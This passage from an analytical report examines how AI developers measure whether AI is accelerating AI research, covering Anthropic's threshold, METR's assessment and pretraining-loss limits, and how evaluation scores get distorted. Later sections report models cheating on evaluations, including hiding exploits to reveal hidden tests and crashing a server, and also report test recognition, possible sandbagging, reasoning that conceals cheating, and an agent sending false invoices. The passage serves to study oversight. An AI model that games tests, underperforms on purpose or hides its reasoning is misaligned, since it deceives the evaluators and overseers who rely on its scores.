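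The follow-up removed the best evidence that AI slows experienced programmers down, but it gave no new reason to trust their own estimates. It also exposed a weakness of uplift trials that the biology studies had largely avoided. Novices in a laboratory would accept eight weeks without AI, but people who depend on it for their daily work may refuse. Control groups will therefore be harder to recruit as AI becomes more useful to researchers.

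### What the tests and the staff can establish

Skill tests could show that models were unable to replace a researcher only while models failed them. Passing is weak evidence that a model could replace one, because the weaknesses Anthropic's staff described are mostly in work without a clear goal or an automatic score. Harder tests would restore some of the lost reassurance, but they would need to include longer and vaguer projects, which are expensive to build and hard to grade.

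Staff are good at identifying what a model still does badly, but poor at estimating how much faster it makes them. In METR's first trial, programmers overestimated their speed with AI by a factor of about 1.5. If Anthropic's staff overestimated by the same factor, their median estimate of a 100% gain would mean a true gain of about 34%. Nobody knows whether they did, because they had better models and more practice than the programmers in the trial. They may also have underestimated how close the model was to replacing a colleague, because of how the survey framed that question.

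Concrete failures are more convincing than either estimate. Anthropic also looked at how its staff were using Opus 4.6 and found a significant number of real research tasks that the model had failed but a junior researcher would have found straightforward. A few well-documented cases like these are enough to show that a model can't do a junior researcher's whole job, but not to show how much it speeds up the people who use it.

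Some researchers have tried to estimate AI's effect on researchers' output from records of work. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. METR researcher Kwa (2026) infers that coding agents alone had more than doubled researchers' effective output, though others at METR disagree. The inference assumes that the code is as good and as concise as before. If AI-assisted code were 47% longer for the same work, as in METR's first trial, the eightfold increase would shrink to about 5.4-fold.

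Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) reports OpenAI figures showing 3.1 agent-workdays of effort for every eight hours of human labour in the company's research organisation. In June, the agents' total was still below the humans'. The new figure is equivalent to about three assistants for each researcher, and OpenAI's lower threshold requires the help of only one. But the threshold specifies an excellent mid-career engineer, and the figures measure effort, so a day an agent spends on a dead end counts the same as a day in which it solves the problem.

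## AI research: the measured pace of progress

Staff estimates, research tasks and counts of agents' working hours are all measures of the work that goes into AI research. A developer can also measure the result of that work, which is how fast its models improve. This outcome is almost the same as the threat, because people fear progress too fast to control. But a developer can measure a year's progress only when most of the year is over.

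### Two years of progress in one

In the version of its policy in force since July 8, 2026, Anthropic gives two ways to reach its threshold for automated research. One is for its models to become able to replace all of its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times their cost. The other is a "dramatic acceleration" in AI progress, in which models improve as much in one year as they would have in two at the earlier pace.

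That doubling applies to compound growth. In the policy's example, training runs use three times as much computing power each year, and better methods make that computing power three times as effective, so models improve as if computing power had grown ninefold. Two years at that rate produce an 81-fold gain. A company moving at double the pace would therefore make that gain in one year, rather than an 18-fold gain.

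A doubling in the pace of progress counts only if the new pace is twice both what Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI and the fastest pace it saw over at least three generations of models before AI contributed much. Automated research, rather than extra staff or computers, must be a plausible cause of a substantial part of the gain. The trend must also look likely to produce even greater acceleration if it continues.

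These conditions exclude a case that could be quite common. Suppose good ideas became scarce and the pace of progress would have halved without AI tools, but the tools restored it. AI would have doubled the pace, yet models would be improving no faster than before. Anthropic decided in July that this case would not meet the threshold, because it gives more reason to expect steady progress than runaway progress. That is sensible for a threshold meant to catch the start of self-reinforcing progress, but a company could come to depend heavily on AI to do its research without meeting it.

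The reasoning behind a trigger based on the pace of progress resembles Karnofsky's 2024 proposal that every threshold have a limit evaluation. For AI research, the closest thing to a limit evaluation is the pace of research, which a company can observe without simulating anything. Anthropic added a threshold for models that significantly advance AI development in October 2024, and made dramatic acceleration a separate level in March 2025.

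Anthropic reworded the definition in April 2026 and again in July, and concedes that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize". The July wording took effect one week before the date covered by the company's next risk report. Anthropic explained the change openly, and nothing suggests that it chose the timing to avoid a result. Still, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz expects any leading developer to modify a threshold, or find a way to ignore it, when a model technically crosses it but seems harmless.

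### Why a slope takes so long to change

To measure the pace of progress, a company needs a scale that covers both old and new models. Anthropic uses its own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which Epoch AI designed to combine the results of many benchmarks into one number. The pace is the slope of a line through the models' scores, plotted by date. A rise of 12 points in one year and 24 in the next would mean that the pace had doubled. This assumes that a point near the top of the scale represents as much progress as a point lower down, which nobody can check directly.

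The slope lags behind the research for two reasons. A model gets a score only after the company has trained and tested it, so the score reflects ideas that are already months old. Calculating a slope also requires more than one score, which means waiting for further results.

Suppose a company's index has risen by one point a month for years and now stands at 100. The company finishes a model every two months. Some models are smaller or more specialised, so their scores scatter around the trend with a standard deviation of 1.5 points. Then the true pace doubles to two points a month. The last column shows the 95% range of paces an analyst could infer from the new models alone, if their scores fell on the faster trend.

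| Months since the change | New models | Score at the old pace | Score at double the pace | Inferred pace (points a month) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 102 | 104 | none possible |
| 4 | 2 | 104 | 108 | −0.1 to 4.1 |
| 6 | 3 | 106 | 112 | 1.0 to 3.0 |
| 8 | 4 | 108 | 116 | 1.3 to 2.7 |
| 10 | 5 | 110 | 120 | 1.5 to 2.5 |
| 12 | 6 | 112 | 124 | 1.6 to 2.4 |

The analyst can't rule out the old pace until the fourth model, after eight months. If each model also takes three months to train and test, the total delay is eleven months. By then the company has made progress that would have taken 22 months at the old rate, which is nearly the two years in the threshold.

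The analyst could act sooner by comparing the new models with the old trend line, since the second new model is already four points above it. But a single breakthrough could lift every later model by four points without changing the slope, and the analyst would need several more models to tell such a jump from an acceleration. Even after a full year, the analyst would know that progress had sped up but not whether its pace had doubled, because the estimated speedup would still range from 1.6 to 2.4 times.

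A company can detect a change in pace sooner if it also measures models that it never releases. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), the data from public models alone could be explained by a one-time jump with Anthropic's Mythos and an otherwise unchanged pace. Adding recent internal models makes that explanation much harder to defend and raises the estimated acceleration from about 1.7 times to about 1.9 times. Outsiders who see only public releases will therefore usually notice a change later than the company does.

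The index can also miss gains in AI research ability. An internal model that Anthropic calls Model 2 scored only 1.5 points above Mythos 5, which Mowshowitz equates to about a month of progress. But on a test of diagnosing problems from Anthropic's past research, Model 2 solved 63%, compared with 50% for Mythos 5. Anthropic thinks a model that could replace its research staff would score about 85% on that test.

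### From "not yet" to "met" in three months

Anthropic's view of its threshold changed quickly in the second half of 2026. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) traces most of the change through the company's filings for its stock market listing.

| Date | Document | Position on the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| August 14 | Anthropic's risk report | AI had sped up research by less than a factor of 2 as of July 15 |
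| October 26 | Prospectus | Anthropic might not notice an acceleration until after it had happened |
| November 2 | First amendment | This had already happened once, and Anthropic "may imminently meet" the threshold |
| November 5 | METR's review and assessment | Plausibly crossed by July 15; progress about twice as fast by October |
| November 9 | System card for Mythos 5.2 | This model has not met it, "though this assessment is uncertain" |
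| November 10 | Second amendment | Met, on the basis of what Anthropic expects |

The public and private versions of the August report differed in emphasis. The public version acknowledged a substantial speed-up from AI, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the company's private central estimate was just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall".

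METR, which read the private version of the report, calculated that one of its leading indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two", and this is hard to dispute. At 1.97 times the old pace, a company makes about 23.6 months' worth of progress in a year, compared with 24 months' worth at exactly double the pace. No index could detect a difference that small, which amounts to eleven days of progress.

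In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the evaluators agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from its July models was low, but thought it plausible that the company had already crossed its threshold. However, Zinner notes that most of the relevant researchers at both METR and Anthropic lean towards thinking that the threshold had not been crossed by then. The two sides disagreed mainly about how to describe a very borderline case.

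How a company should treat a borderline result depends on what the threshold is for. Anthropic's report describes a doubling of the pace of progress as "a potential early warning" and not as proof that the threat has arrived. The threat is a year in which AI research drives a gain equivalent to between a thousand and ten billion times as much computing power. Because gains compound, doubling a pace of ninefold a year, the policy's example, would produce an 81-fold gain in a year. A thousandfold gain would take only about three times the original pace, and a ten-billionfold gain about ten times. A company that waits until it is sure the pace has doubled may not have much room left before it triples.

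### What METR found inside Anthropic

For METR's larger study, its staff worked at Anthropic from August 12 to October 29, held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing power and staffing, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. Their conclusion covers only well-specified tasks.

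On Anthropic's index alone, METR estimated that scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. The 95% confidence interval is 1.5 to 2.8, but it accounts only for the uncertainty in each model's score. Other reasonable assumptions, such as a different distribution of task difficulty, give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of them fit the data about equally well.

The estimate also falls to 1.4 when METR includes other developers' models. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier figures may be too low, in which case 1.9 probably exaggerates the change, or that Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do. Anthropic's progress was also relatively slow for a time before late 2025, which makes the later acceleration look larger. The policy uses a stricter baseline, the fastest sustained pace before AI helped much. If that pace was 20% above METR's baseline,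 an acceleration of 1.9 becomes about 1.6.

METR then estimated how much of the change came from AI. It confidently ruled out faster growth in training compute, the computing power used to make a model. It thinks other factors played a large part in late 2025, but by October 2026 AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. For an acceleration of 1.9, AI would have contributed 0.72 of the extra 0.9 and raised the pace to about 1.7 by itself. The 80% is a subjective judgement, and Anthropic's staff had no consensus on the figure.

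Readers can't check much of this. METR discloses in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers go faster. That is a real concern, since an account of what speeds up AI research could itself speed it up. But the public is left with the index, the weaker part of the case, and has to take METR's word for the rest.

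### A threshold met on expectation

Anthropic based its November 10 announcement on its overall rate of progress and what it expects from future models, "rather than on what we have observed from current models". None of the measurements above had to reach 2, because the policy applies when Anthropic observes or expects a doubling.

This does not contradict the previous day's system card, in which Anthropic judged that Mythos 5.2 had not met the threshold, because pace is a property of a sequence of models rather than of any single model. A pace trigger is therefore awkward for a policy that works by holding back a dangerous model, since there may be no particular model to hold back. It fits better with safeguards on the company's own research, such as Anthropic's plan to log all critical AI development and search the logs for signs of trouble.

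A company can avoid the lag by acting on what it expects. In the worked example, a company that correctly foresaw the doubling could have acted eleven months before the index confirmed it. But outsiders then have even less to examine. Anthropic has not specified which future models it means, how much acceleration it expects or when, and the evidence that METR could not publish includes forecasts for future models. With the same data, a less candid company could have declared the threshold met months earlier or put off doing so for another year.

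### From doubled progress to faster researchers

Doubling the pace of progress requires much more than doubling what researchers get done. Cotra (2026) estimates how much more in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. She works at METR but took no part in its assessment and has not seen the redacted evidence.

Cotra separates growth in training compute from "compute multipliers", the improvements in method that let a company get more out of each unit of computing power. AI researchers speed up the multipliers but not the growth in compute. In the policy's example, each contributes a threefold gain a year. If the total annual gain rises from ninefold to 81-fold while training compute still grows only threefold, the multipliers have to supply the other 27-fold, which is three years' worth of improvement in one. If they had initially contributed two-thirds of progress instead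 of half, they would need to improve 2.5 times as fast. Cotra estimates 2.5 to 3 times, which she widens to 2 to 3 because she is unsure how large the speed-up is and how much of it comes from AI.

Her next step is to ask how much extra labour this takes. Researchers also need computing power to try out their ideas, so they would not find improvements twice as fast merely by working twice as fast. Cotra uses a Cobb-Douglas function, a standard formula in economics for combining two inputs, and gives them equal weight:

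*g* = *k* × √(*L* × *C*)

Here *g* is the rate at which researchers find multipliers, *L* is their effective labour, *C* is the computing power available for experiments and *k* is a constant. If *C* stays the same, doubling *g* takes four times as much labour and tripling it takes nine times as much. Her estimate of a 4- to 9-fold gain comes from these two figures.

The result depends heavily on the equal weights, for which Cotra claims no more than that they make a very simple model.

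| Weight given to labour | Labour gain if multipliers come twice as fast | Labour gain if they come three times as fast |
|---|---|---|
| Two-thirds | 2.8 | 5.2 |
| Half (Cotra's assumption) | 4 | 9 |
| One-third | 8 | 27 |

Cotra then raises her estimate to perhaps tenfold for the present. Faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner, and the number of human researchers grows no faster than before, so AI has to provide more and more help just to maintain the new pace. By a tenfold gain, she means the equivalent of each researcher having ten days for every calendar day. Giving every researcher nine colleagues would achieve less, because they would get in one another's way.

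In informal polls on Slack, Anthropic's staff said that the company's best internal model made them about 12 times as fast. Cotra notes that this closely matches her tenfold figure, but the match deserves little weight because staff voted with emoji reactions, METR treated the polls as very loose evidence, and its 2025 trial had already shown how unreliable such estimates can be.

Cotra believes that Anthropic has already crossed its threshold, but her calculation doesn't support this because it assumes that progress has doubled. The calculation is more useful in reverse, as a check on claims about productivity. With her weights and the policy's example, if a company's researchers really were twice as productive, multipliers would arrive 1.4 times as fast and the overall pace would rise by only about 20%, far short of the threshold.

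If the doubling is real, the speedup could grow. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. Anthropic redacted the analysis behind that finding.

### Code volume and the share of research led by Claude

Activity inside a company changes before its models' scores do, so it could provide earlier warning than an index of those scores. In its May 2026 review of Anthropic's previous risk report, METR (2026) recommended publishing more leading indicators of this kind. Two such indicators have since risen sharply, but it is hard to estimate the pace of progress from either.

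Merged code at Anthropic had risen eightfold by the second quarter of 2026. The rise began in 2025, when Claude started running code instead of only suggesting it. Anthropic warns that the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the real gain in productivity. The company's October filing put daily code per engineer in the third quarter at more than 45 times the 2024 level. If the two figures measure the same thing, code output rose more than fivefold from one quarter to the next, while no estimate of the pace of progress changed by nearly as much.

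When code takes less work to write, people have reason to write more of it. One researcher told METR that staff used to skip experiments that took a day or two to set up, and now try far more ideas. Some of those experiments will lead to better models, but even those that lead nowhere add to the total amount of code written.

Anthropic also estimated in September that Claude had led 26% of its AI research and development work in August, under human supervision, compared with less than 1% in February. Mowshowitz reports that the writer Benjamin Todd extrapolated the company's data and projected that Claude would lead Anthropic's research by mid-2027. The share of work Claude leads is closer to what the threshold is about than lines of code are. But Anthropic's own models supplied the ratings, and deciding what counts as leading requires judgment.

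Even if accurate, a share of 26% is weak evidence about speed. If people spent no time on 26% of the work and did the rest as before, they would finish in 74% of the time, a 1.35-fold speedup. Cotra's calculation requires at least a fourfold speedup. Most of that would have to come from AI helping with projects that people still lead, which the share doesn't include. Both indicators are good reasons for a company to examine its pace more closely, but a trigger set at 26% or at 45 times as much code would be arbitrary.

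### Pretraining loss

Another early signal comes from the models themselves, before the company has finished training them. A developer first trains a language model to predict text, which is called pretraining. It then uses reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems and the training process rewards good answers. Pretraining loss measures how badly the model predicts text after the first stage:

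loss = −(1/*N*) × Σ ln *p*

The sum runs over *N* fragments of text that the model has not seen, and *p* is the probability the model gave to the fragment that actually came next. A perfect predictor would have a loss of zero. Researchers often quote perplexity instead, which is e raised to the power of the loss.

OpenAI has tracked this figure privately since at least 2019, and since GPT-3.5 it has used its internal code as the test text. The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) reports that the loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, and that models began to solve open mathematical problems once it reached about 0.76. In terms of perplexity, the models' uncertainty fell from the equivalent of choosing among 2.7 equally likely fragments to choosing among 2.1. This drop looks small for such a large difference in ability.

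Loss has several advantages over the capability index as a warning. A company knows it as soon as pretraining ends, before reinforcement learning and final tests, and measuring it doesn't require testers to find the right prompts or tools. Lorica observes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (2026) that loss has kept falling as successive benchmarks became obsolete. Unlike a count of computing power, loss also reflects better methods. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish disclosed that the company had trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than 10²⁶ operations each, some with far fewer, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026).

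On November 22, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the company's loss curve and proposed using such figures to slow AI development. Companies would adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements, and would cross each limit only after reaching a particular milestone in understanding and monitoring what their models do. This is an if-then commitment in Karnofsky's sense, but the trigger is a very general precursor instead of a dangerous ability. Nobody knew in advance that models would begin solving open problems at a loss of 0.76, and nobody knows what the next drop of the same size will bring, so a limit would have to rest on guesswork or leave a wide margin.

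### Kaplan's objections

Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, replied on December 4 with the company's loss curve. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) calls loss an excellent research tool but argues that it has three drawbacks as the basis for a limit. The most important is that loss doesn't account for reinforcement learning. He compares the loss of four OpenAI models with their scores on Anthropic's capability index.

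| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o3 have almost the same loss, but their scores differ by 22 points, more than a year of progress at the rate of 1.5 points a month that Mowshowitz used. A loss limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but not o3, the more capable model. Three Anthropic models, Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet, also had nearly equal losses but scored 130, 133 and 140.

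Kaplan also argues that a company could get round the limit with almost no effort. Changing the training method or test format can make the loss look worse without weakening the model. This is sandbagging by the developer, and it is easier than most cheating because the company has to do worse on a test rather than better.

His remaining objection is that a cap on pretraining would push companies towards reinforcement learning, which he considers more likely to produce models that behave in unintended ways. 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026) reports that Anthropic has thousands of reinforcement learning environments, and has evidence that flawed ones contributed to some of its recent incidents. If he is right, a limit on loss could increase the danger even if it slowed progress.

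These are strong arguments against relying on loss alone, but Pachocki's proposed limits would also use other measurements. Kaplan's alternative is to track loss alongside a model's overall ability after all its training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. The combination makes sense because loss would give the earliest signal and the measure of overall ability would catch what reinforcement learning had added. But Anthropic and METR struggled to measure the speedup in AI research between August and November, so including it would bring back the delay that using loss avoids.

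Any common limit would also need a common scale. OpenAI and Anthropic each measure loss on their own private code, so outsiders can compare how steeply the two curves fall but not the values themselves. If the companies agreed on a shared text, it might end up in training data and lower the loss without any real improvement in the models. An independent evaluator could keep the text secret and test every company's models on it, but companies would have to let the evaluator run their unreleased models. METR neither asked for nor received such access during its eleven weeks at Anthropic.

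## Scores that are too high or too low

A company that can worsen its own loss figure on purpose can distort other measures too. The model may also cheat, or behave differently because it recognises the test. After release, outsiders may add better tools that raise the model's ability above its tested level. A score that is too low can leave a dangerous model without safeguards, while scores that are too high cause false alarms, and people may stop trusting the trigger after a few of them.

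### Training for the test and choosing it

Developers have a motive to keep scores low on tests of danger, but they want high scores on tests of useful work because high scores help sell a model. Some tests serve both purposes. When OpenAI released a model, it used to report results on SWE-bench Verified, a checked set of 500 SWE-bench coding problems, and it also tracks progress in coding under its Preparedness Framework.

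The best-documented distortion is contamination, in which a test's questions or answers end up in a model's training data. This can happen by accident because developers train models on the same public code that test designers use. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that every leading model tested could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the problem for some tasks. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 had solved 31 problems that the company considered almost impossible. One required a setting that the problem description didn't mention, and the model's written reasoning drew on information about that setting from later versions of the software.

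OpenAI also examined 138 problems that its o3 model often failed, and found serious faults in 82 of them (59.4%). Those 82 problems make up 16% of the test, so a model that had never seen the answers would struggle to score above 84%. The best published score was already 80.9%.

OpenAI recommended a newer test, SWE-Bench Pro, but withdrew the recommendation after estimating that about 30% of its tasks were broken too. If all the broken tasks had been impossible, no model could have scored much above 70%, yet the best score had reached 80.3%. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* partly explains the difference by reporting that some tasks have tests that check too little and accept incomplete fixes, which makes a model look better than it is. Other tasks have tests that are too strict and reject correct work, which makes a model look worse than it is.

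*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) measures how much contamination can add to a score, using 20 benchmarks and four public base models, which have had only their pretraining. Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base wrote out 96% of the problems in HumanEval, a coding test, with their reference solutions, without being shown them during the experiment. Counting every leaked item as wrong cut the model's average score from 85% to 69% and moved it from first place to last. DeepSeek's model lost only 1.5 points. The correction is harsh, since ERNIE could surely have solved some of the leaked problems unaided, so its true ability is probably between the 69% and 85% scores.

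A model's score also depends on which test is used. VentureBeat reports that Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 39% on SWE-Bench Pro but zero on DeepSWE, a newer set of coding tasks. Contamination may explain some of that gap, though DeepSWE may also be harder. A developer would prefer to quote the SWE-Bench Pro score when selling the model and the DeepSWE score when trying to stay below a threshold. A policy that names its tests in advance removes this choice, but only if the developer can't later reword the threshold. Anthropic reworded its threshold for faster research twice in 2026.

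By November 2026, models were doing suspiciously well on DeepSWE too. When researchers slightly changed 89 of its tasks, Kimi K3.1 Pro, a Chinese model, fell from 84% to 68%, and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash fell by 13 points. The changes may have made some tasks harder, so these drops are not conclusive. Another benchmark provides stronger evidence. When Kimi was asked to list its instructions for a task that required a harmony in the style of Bach, it included the four vocal ranges that the hidden tests checked, which the instructions had never mentioned. A good musician might have guessed these ranges, but Kimi stated hidden rules while working on 9 of 63 tasks, and its predecessor did so on only one.

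Contamination makes a model look more capable than it is, so it is more likely to trigger a danger threshold too early than too late. But a developer can then dismiss a worrying score as memorisation. OpenAI guarded against this by testing Astra's cyber skills on recently disclosed flaws as well as on a benchmark.

### Models that cheat

A model cheats when it passes a task in a way that defeats the purpose of the test. Researchers at CAISI, the US government's centre for AI standards, searched their records for examples. Hamin and Edelman, in *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, report successful cheating in 0.1% to 4.8% of attempts, depending on the test and the method, and these figures are all lower bounds. The highest comes from a cyber test in which agents crashed a server instead of exploiting the intended flaw.

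More models try to cheat than succeed. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from July 2026, found that all five models tested tried to cheat without being prompted to. The rate of attempts ranged from 7.8% of runs for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*.

Cheating can distort a score far more than these rates suggest, because it may be concentrated in the tasks that matter most. In June, METR (2026) tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon and got very different estimates depending on how it scored the model's cheating.

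| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counted as failures (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counted as successes | more than 270 hours | none given |

The highest estimate is about 24 times the lowest. At one doubling every 3.6 months, that difference equals more than 16 months of progress. If a policy had required stronger safeguards at a central estimate of 40 hours, whether the model reached that threshold would have depended on the scoring rule.

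METR did not consider any of the three figures robust. Its usual method probably gives too low a figure, since a model that cheats might also have been able to do the task honestly. Some of the cheating also required skill. In one case, the model hid exploits in its intermediate submissions to reveal the tests that would grade it. Someone assessing the risk of cyberattack should take that skill into account, even though a customer who wants working software should count the attempt as a failure.

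Testers can't correct for cheating by subtracting a standard amount, because cheating rates vary widely between models. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* reports cheating in 0.8% of GPT-6.2 Astra's runs on ordinary tasks and 18.6% of Gemini 4 Hydrogen's. OpenAI and Google released the two models within a week of each other, so training seems to matter a great deal. AISI found no clear link between a model's ability and how often it tried to cheat. NIST, the US standards agency that houses CAISI, cites an experiment with impossible tasks in which more capable models generally cheated more. The two findings may be compatible, because cheating is the only way to pass an impossible task.

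### Models that recognise a test

AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) summarises its recent tests of models before release. In one test, an early version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026) also reports this figure.

A model can consider whether it is being tested without acting on the thought. Anthropic looked for signs that awareness of being tested had shaped a specific choice, and found them in 43% of Mythos 5.2's transcripts, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. But *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) points out that Anthropic offers little or no estimate of how much the model's behaviour changed or in which direction. Nobody can adjust the results without such an estimate.

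Both figures come from tests of how a model behaves, so they are little evidence of whether recognising a test changes a model's scores on tests of ability. Recognition can change those scores, as it did when Claude Fable 5.2 recognised the vending simulation. Models can also be wrong about what is real. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) found that Mythos 5 frequently reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the real people it was targeting were part of a simulation.

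A model could also deliberately underperform. METR judged in 2025 that GPT-5 was unlikely to be doing so, but that is weak reassurance about newer models, which are harder to monitor.

### Ability that appears after the test

The elicitation gap is the difference between the ability testers bring out in a model and the ability someone with more money, more time or better tools could bring out. AISI measured part of this gap by varying how many tokens an agent could use on each task. Raising the limit from one million to ten million increased performance on software tasks by about 25%. About 8% of AISI's narrow cyber tasks took agents at least ten million tokens to solve, and some of those took 50 million. Agents would fail all of these tasks under the 2.5 million limit that AISI uses for its cyber time horizon.

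If the 25% is a relative gain, a model that scored 44% with the smaller token budget would score 55% with the budget ten times larger. A trigger set at 50% would then fire only with the larger budget. A developer could avoid the trigger by ending its tests early, without falsifying any results.

Scores depend on tools as well as budgets, as Anthropic found when it tested Claude Opus 4.6 with experimental software. *Frontier Lag* (2026) cites METR's finding that, for certain tasks, elicitation made more difference than the model version. A new model could therefore look weaker than an older one if it was tested less carefully.

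The same gap appears after release if outsiders build better tools, and it is hardest to deal with when the model's weights are public.

### Which triggers are easiest to distort

A test's secrecy and age probably affect how easy it is to train for more than its length does. Short skill tests should be the easiest, because a developer can collect or imitate the questions with little effort, and HumanEval fits this expectation. But ERNIE reproduced none of the problems in MATH-500, which is also public and made up of short problems, and there are signs of overfitting on the longer coding tasks in DeepSWE.

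Short tests are not clearly easier to recognise than long ones. An isolated question about a security flaw looks like an exam, but a long simulation gives a model more chances to notice something artificial, such as too many suppliers going out of business. Real tasks with real customers should be the hardest to mistake for a test, though Mythos 5's errors about real people show that this isn't certain.

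Scores on outcome measures that use long tasks are harder to inflate by cheating only if something other than a program checks the results. In Active Site's trial, participants couldn't produce a virus by tampering with a scoring script. METR's long software tasks had no such protection. When METR excluded GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating attempts, it had no data for several of the most informative long tasks.

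There is better evidence that weak elicitation can hide a model's ability to finish a long project. In the ten-step example, better tools that raised a model's success rate at each step from 80% to 85% would nearly double its chance of finishing. The laboratory trial had a similar problem with its human participants, many of whom used the models clumsily.

Revenue is hard to suppress without hurting the business, though no developer has yet tested this by making revenue a trigger for safeguards. An agent can also try to inflate its own sales, as one did by sending strangers false invoices. The evidence that revenue lags behind dangerous capabilities is much stronger, because Astra's skill at cyberattack was far ahead of its success in business.

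### How well the remedies work

Keeping test items private is the main defence against contamination, and Gray Swan does this for its benchmarks. *GIM* (2026) is a new benchmark with public and private halves. Ability estimates from the two halves correlated at about 0.97 across 47 model configurations, which suggests that training on the public half had not inflated the scores. The comparison will be more useful as the benchmark ages, when a growing gap between the halves would reveal contamination.

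Keeping a test's questions private prevents outsiders from checking them for faults. OpenAI found many of SWE-Bench Pro's faults by having five engineers read each suspect task. A private test with the same faults might produce misleading scores for years unless its owner paid for a similar audit.

To catch cheating, testers review transcripts of what a model did. AISI does this by hand for all its published capability results, and to the best of its knowledge, no successful cheating has inflated them. It also uses an automated monitor to search large numbers of runs. According to NIST, CAISI's automated reviewer became more reliable when it was given each task's intended solution for comparison.

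Some cheating still goes undetected. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) compared an automated monitor with a check for unusually high scores. In one set of runs, the monitor found four cases and the score check found three. Two of these were the same, so together they found five. If the methods missed cases independently, there were probably about six in total (4 × 3 ÷ 2). The real number could be higher, since both methods would tend to miss a subtle cheat that earned an ordinary score.

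Asking the model is less reliable. In AISI's experiments, models described their cheating as wrong less than half the time. Their written reasoning often didn't help either. GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning gave no sign of the cheating in 40% of cases, and Claude Opus 4.7 wrote no reasoning for the relevant action in 87%. MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) cites a more encouraging study by Kunvar Thaman, in which 72% of cheating episodes included an explicit rationale. That is not far from the 60% of cases in which GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning gave some sign of cheating, so how useful it is to read a model's reasoning may depend mainly on how much the model writes down.

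This remedy may get weaker. Without writing out any working, GPT-6 Astra can solve problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes, compared with a previous best of about six minutes. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports that many of the properties that make models easy to monitor are weakening, some faster than AISI had anticipated.

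Outside evaluators have less reason than a developer to want a low score, but they depend on the developer for access. For its study of GPT-5.6 Sol, METR received a version without the usual safeguards and could read the model's raw reasoning, which both help with elicitation. But OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions based on confidential information. METR says it changed none of its conclusions after OpenAI's review, but warns readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight. When cheating spoiled its own measurement, METR relied partly on benchmark scores from OpenAI to judge that the model was below OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI research. This made the judgement less independent than it looked, though it may well have been right.

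A safety margin is the only one of these remedies that allows for abilities nobody has yet seen. If better elicitation could raise scores by a quarter, a developer worried about a true score of 50% should act at 40%. But the newest models AISI tested kept improving as token budgets rose above 100 million, so a quarter is not an upper limit. Frameworks can also be vague about how they allow for later improvements. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave one company's framework 25% for explaining how it factors in improvements made after training.

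No reasonable margin would have covered the 24-fold range in GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon. If the threshold were 11 hours, a margin that wide would have triggered safeguards for models that could barely finish half an hour's work. Margins work better for errors that testers can estimate, such as the effect of a larger budget, than for a test whose result depends on what counts as cheating.

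## How safety frameworks and laws turn evidence into triggers

A safety margin works only if the developer has committed in advance to act when a score reaches it. Companies make such commitments in their safety frameworks, and Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI all published new versions between February and July 2026.

### Outcomes, scores and capability levels

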